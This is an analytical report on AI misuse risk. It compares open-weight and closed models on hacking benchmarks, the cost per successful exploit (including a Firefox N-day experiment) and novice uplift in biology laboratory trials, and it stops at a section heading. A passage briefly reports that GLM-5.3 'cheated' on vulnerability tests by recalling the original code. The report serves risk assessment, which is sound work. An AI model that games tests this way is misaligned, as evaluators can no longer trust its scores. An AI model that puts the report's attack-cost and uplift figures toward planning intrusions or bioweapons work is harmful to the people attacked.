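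One of the three objections Puri answers is that limits on compute at least stop attackers from scaling up. Puri replies that scale and impact are different, since the Brexit bots posted only about 65,000 messages and people think they influenced a major political event. That example is weak because Puri dates the campaign to 2017, although the referendum took place in June 2016, and the work cited for the influence is, judging by its title, a study of bots during a British election. Puri's other example, a pathogen that an attacker designs with little compute, supports the point better. Puri concedes that for drone swarms and mass surveillance, more compute means more harm.

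Another objection is that existing rules already cover small models. Puri's reply to this is well supported, because every model in the study falls below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and runs on uncontrolled hardware. The last objection is that companies have their own reasons to defend themselves. Puri cites surveys in which organisations report lacking the money, expertise or incentives to do so.

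Evidence of actual harm is mixed. Puri lists large increases in reported phishing and fraud, but these figures have the usual weaknesses of complaint counts and rarely identify an AI model. More recent polls of American adults, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and conducted in June and September 2026, found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident, though models became much more capable during the year. Two polls three months apart could miss a small or slow rise.

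### How soon frontier performance reaches a gaming card

A forecaster can also fix the hardware, rather than the campaign, and measure how far the models it can run lag behind the best ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on one top gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record scores of leading models and another to those of models that fit on a card, then averaged the time between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 6.3 on a composite index, but 12.4 in a contest where users vote between answers, which is harder to prepare a model for. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the longer figure may be closer to what a user would notice.

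Which models count depends on memory:

memory = weights + working memory for the text + overhead

An RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, and an RTX 4090 one of about 27 billion, if the weights are compressed to about 0.54 bytes per parameter and the text is 8,000 tokens long. A text of that length needs 6.6 gibibytes of working memory. At 20,000 tokens, the working memory grows to about 15 gibibytes, and the largest model that fits on the RTX 5090 shrinks to roughly 25 billion parameters. Long reasoning on a home computer therefore requires a smaller, slower or more heavily compressed model.

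Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate for gaming cards by late November 2026. For open models of any size, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The best open models are often too large for a single card, so the lag on home machines is probably longer. Faster hardware is unlikely to shorten it much while memory grows slowly. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter piece on running models at home, predicts that the maximum memory in these machines will stay at 128 gigabytes through at least the end of 2026, and that improvements will come from software and better models.

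### What the same ability costs to rent

A misuser with no suitable computer can pay a company to run a model, provided the company doesn't notice or doesn't care. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what this costs. They multiplied the tokens a model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, since a cheap token is no bargain if the model uses ten times as many. They then fitted

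log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

to the models that offered the best value at each date between April 2024 and November 2025. Here t is time in years, and logit(score) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The price of a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) a year. That came to 5.3 on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a test of fixing software bugs it was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes no fall at all.

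For open models, where competition keeps profits low, the factors were 4.6 and 4.7. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall a year. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Much of the content in Puri's campaigns is short and simple, so the lower rate may apply.

Epoch AI gives a similar range, very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In its example, reaching 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and five million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a higher estimate of 13-fold a year.

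*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, using a price index built from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 test scores. The price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period.

| Source | Period | What the price is for | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
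| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | fixed score, science questions | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | fixed score, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Epoch AI | April to December 2025 | fixed score, very hard mathematics | about 5-fold |
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | completing tasks | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | a token, whole market | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |

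Zhu's estimate averages over all models on sale, including ones that few careful buyers would choose. The other, higher estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. They fit the question better, because a misuser only needs the cheapest model that works. However, any estimate that holds a test score fixed could be too high, because test questions may have leaked into training data. Zhu found signs of such leaks in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated fall in price by about half under two of three statistical treatments.

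Zhu also uses list prices, and buyers may pay less. Fortune (2026) reported in September that tokens were starting to sell like a commodity. But one of the indices behind that story tracks spending, and it fell partly because most firms use cheaper everyday models.

None of these rates makes much difference to the campaigns in Puri's study. The largest version of the phishing campaign takes 12.5 million tokens, which would cost $1,500 at the $120 per million that Puri quotes for GPT-4 in early 2023, or $100 with a comparable model about 15 times cheaper. The fraud that the campaign imitates took more than $46 million. Falling prices matter more for attacks that need the strongest models and very long outputs. For those attacks, the cost of using the best model available has been rising, by three- to 18-fold a year according to Gundlach and colleagues, and only the cost of matching last year's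 best has fallen.

### Small training budgets in the long run

Puri's misuser relies on somebody else publishing a model, but over a longer period even a small training budget might be enough. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.6-fold each year. The gap in prediction error between their models widens at first but eventually shrinks, because prediction error has a floor. Fogelson and colleagues found the same pattern for bounded measures in general.

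How soon the gap between the rich and poor developer shrinks depends on how fast algorithms improve, and that rate is disputed for small budgets. If a model's avoidable error again falls as A·C^(−α), where C is its effective compute, the rich developer's error becomes negligible first. After that, the gap is just the poor developer's error, which falls as C grows. The working paper assumes that better algorithms double effective compute every eight months, and with hardware gains included, C grows about fourfold a year. If algorithms instead yield the 1.6-fold yearly gain measured in direct tests on small models, C grows only 2.3-fold a year, and closing the gap by any given fraction takes about 70% longer.

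Two models with similar prediction error can also differ greatly in what they can do. The three researchers say their result may not hold for models that learn from synthetic data or from data chosen during training, because such models could acquire skills beyond imitating people. Like Fogelson and colleagues, they also make an exception for contests between opponents. They still expect chip restrictions to become less effective, and want large companies to work out safety procedures while those companies are ahead. The brief adds that rules may later have to cover data, algorithms and new research as well as hardware.

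## Hacking with open-weight models: time lag and cost per attack

The campaigns that Puri studied need a lot of simple text, which small models can already write. Breaking into a computer system takes long, exact work that few people can do, so a strong model makes more difference there than it does in those campaigns. The technical work usually involves finding a vulnerability, a flaw that affects a program's security, and then developing an exploit, code that takes advantage of it.

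Two measures track how fast this ability spreads. Frontier lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model at least as capable

During the lag, defenders can use the closed model to repair their own systems, so the lag sets the length of their preparation window.

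The other measure, cost per successful attack, is the average amount an attacker spends to reach a stated result once. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is a / p. For attempts that cost $10 each and work one time in twenty, the cost per success is $200.

### A lag of four to seven months

The most detailed study of the lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

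GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the institute's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The institute also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then fell behind, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not a leading hacking model even when new. By the definition above, V4-Pro's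 lag on this test is at least seven months, so the headline range of four to seven months describes the best open model rather than open models in general.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the task results. It has fewer networks than tasks, and when a run stalls, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their ability.

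The lag is also a coarse measure because leading models are released months apart. An open-weight model that scores slightly below Opus 4.6 (February 2026) might be matched to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) instead, which would add three months to its lag.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking and to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall, which makes the lag about four months for hacking and six overall. CAISI tested the leading closed models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. A criminal who pays for one of those models gets the version with safeguards, so the open model may help him more than the lag suggests.

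### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

The UK study did not establish whether open models would soon match a jump in capability that closed models made in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix important software first.

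Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The gain was clear for developing exploits but not for finding vulnerabilities. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations were using the model under a programme that offered up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

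Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The developer's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stages after pre-training, and reports that scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than a doubling, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai therefore made a large gain in about ten weeks without pre-training a new model.

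Running GLM-5.3 privately takes far more memory than a home computer has. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its size as 700 billion parameters. The weights would fill 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 350 at half a byte, which is still roughly 11 times the 32 gigabytes on a top gaming card. Most attackers would have to rent datacentre chips or pay a company that hosts the model.

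Testers disagree about how close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview. On 17 September, CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described it as having strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had defended its decision to restrict Mythos Preview by predicting that such abilities would spread. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

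GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview also scored close to each other on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, while CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. These scores are only loosely comparable because Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately. By the time Z.ai reported its result, Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% in Z.ai's comparison.

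GLM-5.3 was further behind on longer attacks. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. GLM-5.3 can't have succeeded in more than 23% of its runs (3/13), even if it completed those three attacks every time. This assumes that both models faced the same 13 scenarios equally often.

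Irregular also found a problem with tests that measure how well models find vulnerabilities. Its researchers had planted flaws in open-source programs, and in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, GLM-5.3 had used what it had memorized of the original code. A model can spot a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original, but a flaw that nobody has discovered yet has no clean original to compare with. Closed models also use memorized code, so the problem inflates scores for both open and closed models and may not affect the lag much.

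The lag is longer on an index that covers many hacking tests than on the exploit tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Open model | Test | Nearest closed match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of January to September 2025 | AISI, unpublished tests | – | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 70 tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
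| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, exploits | Mythos Preview | under 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined hacking tests | frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows describe the same model, yet they differ by as much as the lag narrowed between 2025 and 2026 in the UK study. The lag probably did shrink, because the institute compared the two periods itself, but a forecaster who took one figure from each of two organisations could find a trend in either direction. The lag for hacking is also not consistently shorter or longer than the lag for other abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag at about 4.4 months, which is shorter than Barry's figure for hacking,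 while CAISI found a longer lag overall than for hacking. Predictions of when a capability will become freely available should therefore rely on lags from one kind of test.

Several testers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak, and anyone who has the weights can remove them.

### How token budgets change the result

A limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt can make a model appear less capable than it is. A model that works as an agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, and all of this uses tokens. If it reaches the limit one step before completing the task, the tester records a failure.

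AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the token limit gradually and recorded how results changed. Models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only once they had at least ten million tokens, and a few tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed it in an evaluation with a lower limit.

The researchers also measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to about 14. The tokens needed rise with the human time H roughly as

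tokens ∝ H^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. An hour of human work takes millions of tokens and a week takes billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those include most serious attacks.

Newer models make better use of a large token budget, so measured progress is faster with a larger one. With 2.5 million tokens, the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Among models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to the whole period since late 2024, the horizon would double about every three months.

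A low token limit could also make the lag look too short, by hiding what the newest closed models can do with more tokens. To check for this, AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 of its tasks. The same closed models remained the closest matches, so the limit probably doesn't explain the lag of four to five months on the tasks.

Most attackers can afford larger token budgets. At the institute's estimated prices for the network runs, 50 million tokens cost about $43 with Opus 4.6, $23 with GLM-5.2 and 60 cents with V4-Pro. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars can pay for far longer runs than many evaluations allow. The gains from extra tokens last longest on work that a model can check for itself, such as hacking, where it can run its code and see whether it had the intended effect.

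### What a success costs

Open models are cheaper as well as easier to obtain. AISI compared costs using the developers' advertised prices:

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open model | Closed price divided by open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
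| A network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| A network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |

Only the first two rows show costs per success. Both models solved those tasks every time, so p = 1 and the cost per success equals the cost of an attempt. On harder tasks, the cheaper model may fail more often, which raises its cost per success, and if it never succeeds, more spending won't help. The network rows show the cost of a run however far the model gets, and GLM-5.2 averaged about a third of the way through. The institute rented the open models from other companies, so its own bills may have differed from these figures.

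A model with a low cost per success can also have a low success rate. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, the security company Semgrep tested how well models find flaws in code. The cheapest model listed, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost two cents for each genuine flaw it found, but it found only 6.7% of them. GLM-5.3 cost 15 cents and found 13.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.04 and found 14.3%. GLM-5.2 found 16.0%, slightly more than its successor, so the doubling on exploitation tests was not matched by an improvement on this one.

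ExploitBench shows a similar problem at the expensive end. With occasional hints, Mythos Preview took full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine with 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so with two, according to The Decoder. gentic.news puts the price of the whole test at $36,428 for Mythos Preview, about 12 times the price for GPT-5.5. That works out to roughly $1,700 per success for Mythos Preview and $1,500 for GPT-5.5. The costs are second-hand and GPT-5.5's figure depends on only two successes, but the calculation shows why a forecaster has to fix the list of targets, since the two models have a similar cost per success even though Mythos Preview succeeded on about ten times as many targets.

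### The Firefox experiment

The best cost figures for a complete attack on real software come from Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code days before the updated browser reaches users. Someone who understands a fix may be able to attack people who don't have it yet, which used to take scarce expertise.

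To succeed, the model had to produce a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything further. It had to work alone after a first instruction, using only what was public on the day each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took about 12.

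The whole project against Firefox cost more than $100,000 in computing. Most of this went on experiments and on building a realistic test environment that was cut off from the internet. In the notation used for shared and marginal costs, F was at least about $94,000 and m about $1,000:

| Number of versions attacked | Total, F + nm | Average per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95,000 | $95,000 |
| 6 | $100,000 | $16,700 |
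| 100 | $194,000 | $1,940 |
| 6, using somebody else's set-up | $6,000 | $1,000 |

The hundred-version row assumes that the marginal cost stays the same. The $1,000 figure applies only to an attacker who already has a working set-up. Ament and colleagues designed theirs to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money, but such a person would still have to build the set-up or get it from somebody. Once one person has paid for a set-up, many others can copy it, as with a trained model. The total also leaves out the researchers' salaries. A criminal might need less preparation, since part of the researchers' work went into keeping the experiment realistic and safe.

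The marginal cost of an attack can also rise suddenly. On the most recent versions, the published fixes alone were not enough, and every successful attack relied on another flaw that nobody had reported. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in each attempt. The researchers told Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect attacks to have become harder since then, but nobody has published the current cost per attack.

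Similar attacks on Chrome, with the same model, in the same period and on a comparable budget, failed after about $100,000 of computing. The $1,000 figure therefore holds only for Firefox.

Attacking Chrome could still cost less than $100,000 despite this failure. If all the money had gone on a hundred independent attempts at $1,000 each, and each had a 3% chance of success, all hundred would still fail about one time in twenty. The result would then rule out only success rates above roughly 3%, or costs below about $33,000 per success. Some of the real spending went on preparation, so the evidence is weaker still. Ament and colleagues note that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

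GLM-5.3's high ExploitBench score makes the failure more informative, because that test uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The test gives the model a known flaw and awards full marks for taking control of the engine. Chrome isolates the engine from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who controls it still has more to do. A benchmark can therefore measure one difficult part of an attack accurately but provide little information about the cost of the whole attack.

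In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch AI published its results with the open model GLM-5.3 about four months later, which gives a rough lag for attacks on Firefox. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because GLM-5.3 could pick whichever fixes looked most useful and only had to succeed once per version.

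Defenders can raise the requirements for an attack by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but updates for routers and phones often take weeks or months to reach users, according to KIberblick. This gives attackers more time to work and to profit from each exploit.

### Test networks have no defenders

Most intrusions take more than an exploit against one program. The simulated networks come closer to a whole attack, and open models have begun to complete them. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten runs at one of these networks, The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had finished six and seven out of ten.

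At 100 million tokens per run, Kimi K3 needs up to a billion tokens per success, and the best closed model needs about 140 million. The estimate of Kimi K3's success rate, one in ten runs, is very uncertain, but even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, the tokens would cost little compared with what a successful intrusion can cost a company.

These figures understate what a real attack requires. UK AISI / CAISI point out that the test network has no active defenders or defensive software, that a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm, and that the designers built in a path to the goal. Each run also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to obtain. The institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

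A simple calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a chance q of alerting somebody who stops the attack. A run that would otherwise succeed gets through with probability

(1 − q)^32

If q is 5%, that is about 19%, and the cost per success rises fivefold. If q is 10%, it is about 3%, and the cost rises almost thirtyfold. These values of q are invented, and real steps differ in how much attention they attract. The formula also assumes that the attacker can retry after every failure at the same cost. That is true in a test, where each run starts on a fresh network, but a real company's defenders may close the way in, and spending more on tokens won't necessarily find another.

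Anthropic similarly points out that an attacker with an exploit still has to find suitable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which takes time and resources. A better test would hold the network fixed, add defenders who respond to alerts, and count how many attacks succeed before the attacker loses access.

Records of real attacks don't yet show how much open models have changed hacking. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had taken this as a reason not to ban open models. By the end of the month, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", he was asking whether he had been mistaken (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert 2026). A disclosure isn't an attack, and it can come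 from a defender using the same tools. The absence of attributed attacks is weak evidence too, because someone who runs a model on rented or private machines leaves no record with its developer.

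## Biology: how much expertise AI replaces in trials with novices

An AI model can carry out every step of an attack on a computer network itself, but in biology a person still has to do much of the work by hand in a laboratory, which takes skill. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that a lack of skill holds untrained people back more often than a lack of knowledge. Several groups have tried to measure how much of that skill an AI model can replace, and their results differ sharply between tasks done on a computer and tasks done in a laboratory.

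### Measuring a skill requirement

Skill has no unit comparable to the dollar or the FLOP. Researchers therefore hold a person's skill fixed and measure how often people at that level reach an outcome with AI and without it. The improvement is the uplift. If a share p₀ of people succeed without AI and a share p₁ succeed with it, there are three common ways to report the uplift:

difference = p₁ − p₀

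risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Odds ratios are easy to misread. A rise from 5% to 18% and a rise from 50% to 81% both give an odds ratio of about 4.2, but the first makes success 3.6 times as common and the second only 1.6 times.

Researchers can also measure uplift in terms of expertise, by comparing novices who have AI with experts who don't. If the two groups do equally well on a task, AI has made up for the novices' lack of training on it.

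### Question tests and computer-based tasks

The easiest measurement is to compare a model's score on a set of questions with that of experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a private test of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which experts with doctorates scored 38%. The best models of 2022 scored about 40% lower than the experts. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than them, which works out to roughly 61% of the marks. The test and the expert baseline stayed the same, so the trend is real. But the test measures only how well models answer questions, and a person still has to put those answers to use.

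Question tests also stop being informative once models do well on them. Experts average 22% on a virology test with images. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model). Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to its system card in June, although outside testers judged it more capable than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 also did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on two long written tasks, which Anthropic attributes to shorter answers that left out small steps for which the marking scheme gives credit.

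Tests with people come closer to measuring uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten of the novices had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and each typically did one task, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

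Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large gain, and it put assisted novices ahead of experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
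|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The comparison is not quite fair to the experts, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. On many tests the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, so some novices must have rejected correct answers or asked poor questions.

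The long design task was the only one of the eight where AI didn't help. Everyone who attempted it received the scientific paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage, since nobody had to search for the key source. If so, much of the gain elsewhere came from finding and sorting information. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help with it.

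AISI found a similar gain in written work. Non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who used only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI judged feasibility with a ten-point marking scheme and checked selected procedures in a laboratory. We can't convert the odds ratio into a number of extra successes without the internet group's success rate.

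### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The team, mostly from the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

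Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff trained them in safety but gave them no scientific instruction. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

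There were some signs that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished the task about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, but one significant result by chance would not be surprising when several tasks are each tested in two ways. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

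At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues recorded, more of the AI group than the control group also reached the step. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because a person who stalls early in a task misses all of its later steps, so the result is weaker evidence than the count suggests. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17.

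Romero-Severson and colleagues had already run a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. They gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day task, and five of them could use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices can do alone.

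### Why AI helped more on a screen

Few people in either group finished the core tasks, so Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate gain. They calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But low success rates can't explain all of the difference between the laboratory and on-screen results. If AI had raised the odds as much as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate would have gone from 6.6% to about 23%, or 17 people instead of four. The risk ratio would then have been 3.4, above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped less with laboratory work than with on-screen tasks.

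One possible reason is that written advice teaches hands-on skills poorly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group also found AI less helpful by week eight than in week two.

Wrong advice was another reason, and may have mattered more than it first appeared. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed conversations and notebooks from the trial for SecureBio and RAND. They concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last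 attempt. Poor hand skill may therefore explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. A trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect.

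Some participants may also have used AI badly. For example, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging novices to use it more might not help. Participants received four hours of training in using AI, and a determined misuser could spend far longer learning.

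The trial also limited participants to 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours or less than four full-time weeks, and the rules forbade studying at home. Someone with a year might do much better, with or without AI. The trial was easier than reality in other ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials or combine the tasks into one project.

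### Developers' own trials

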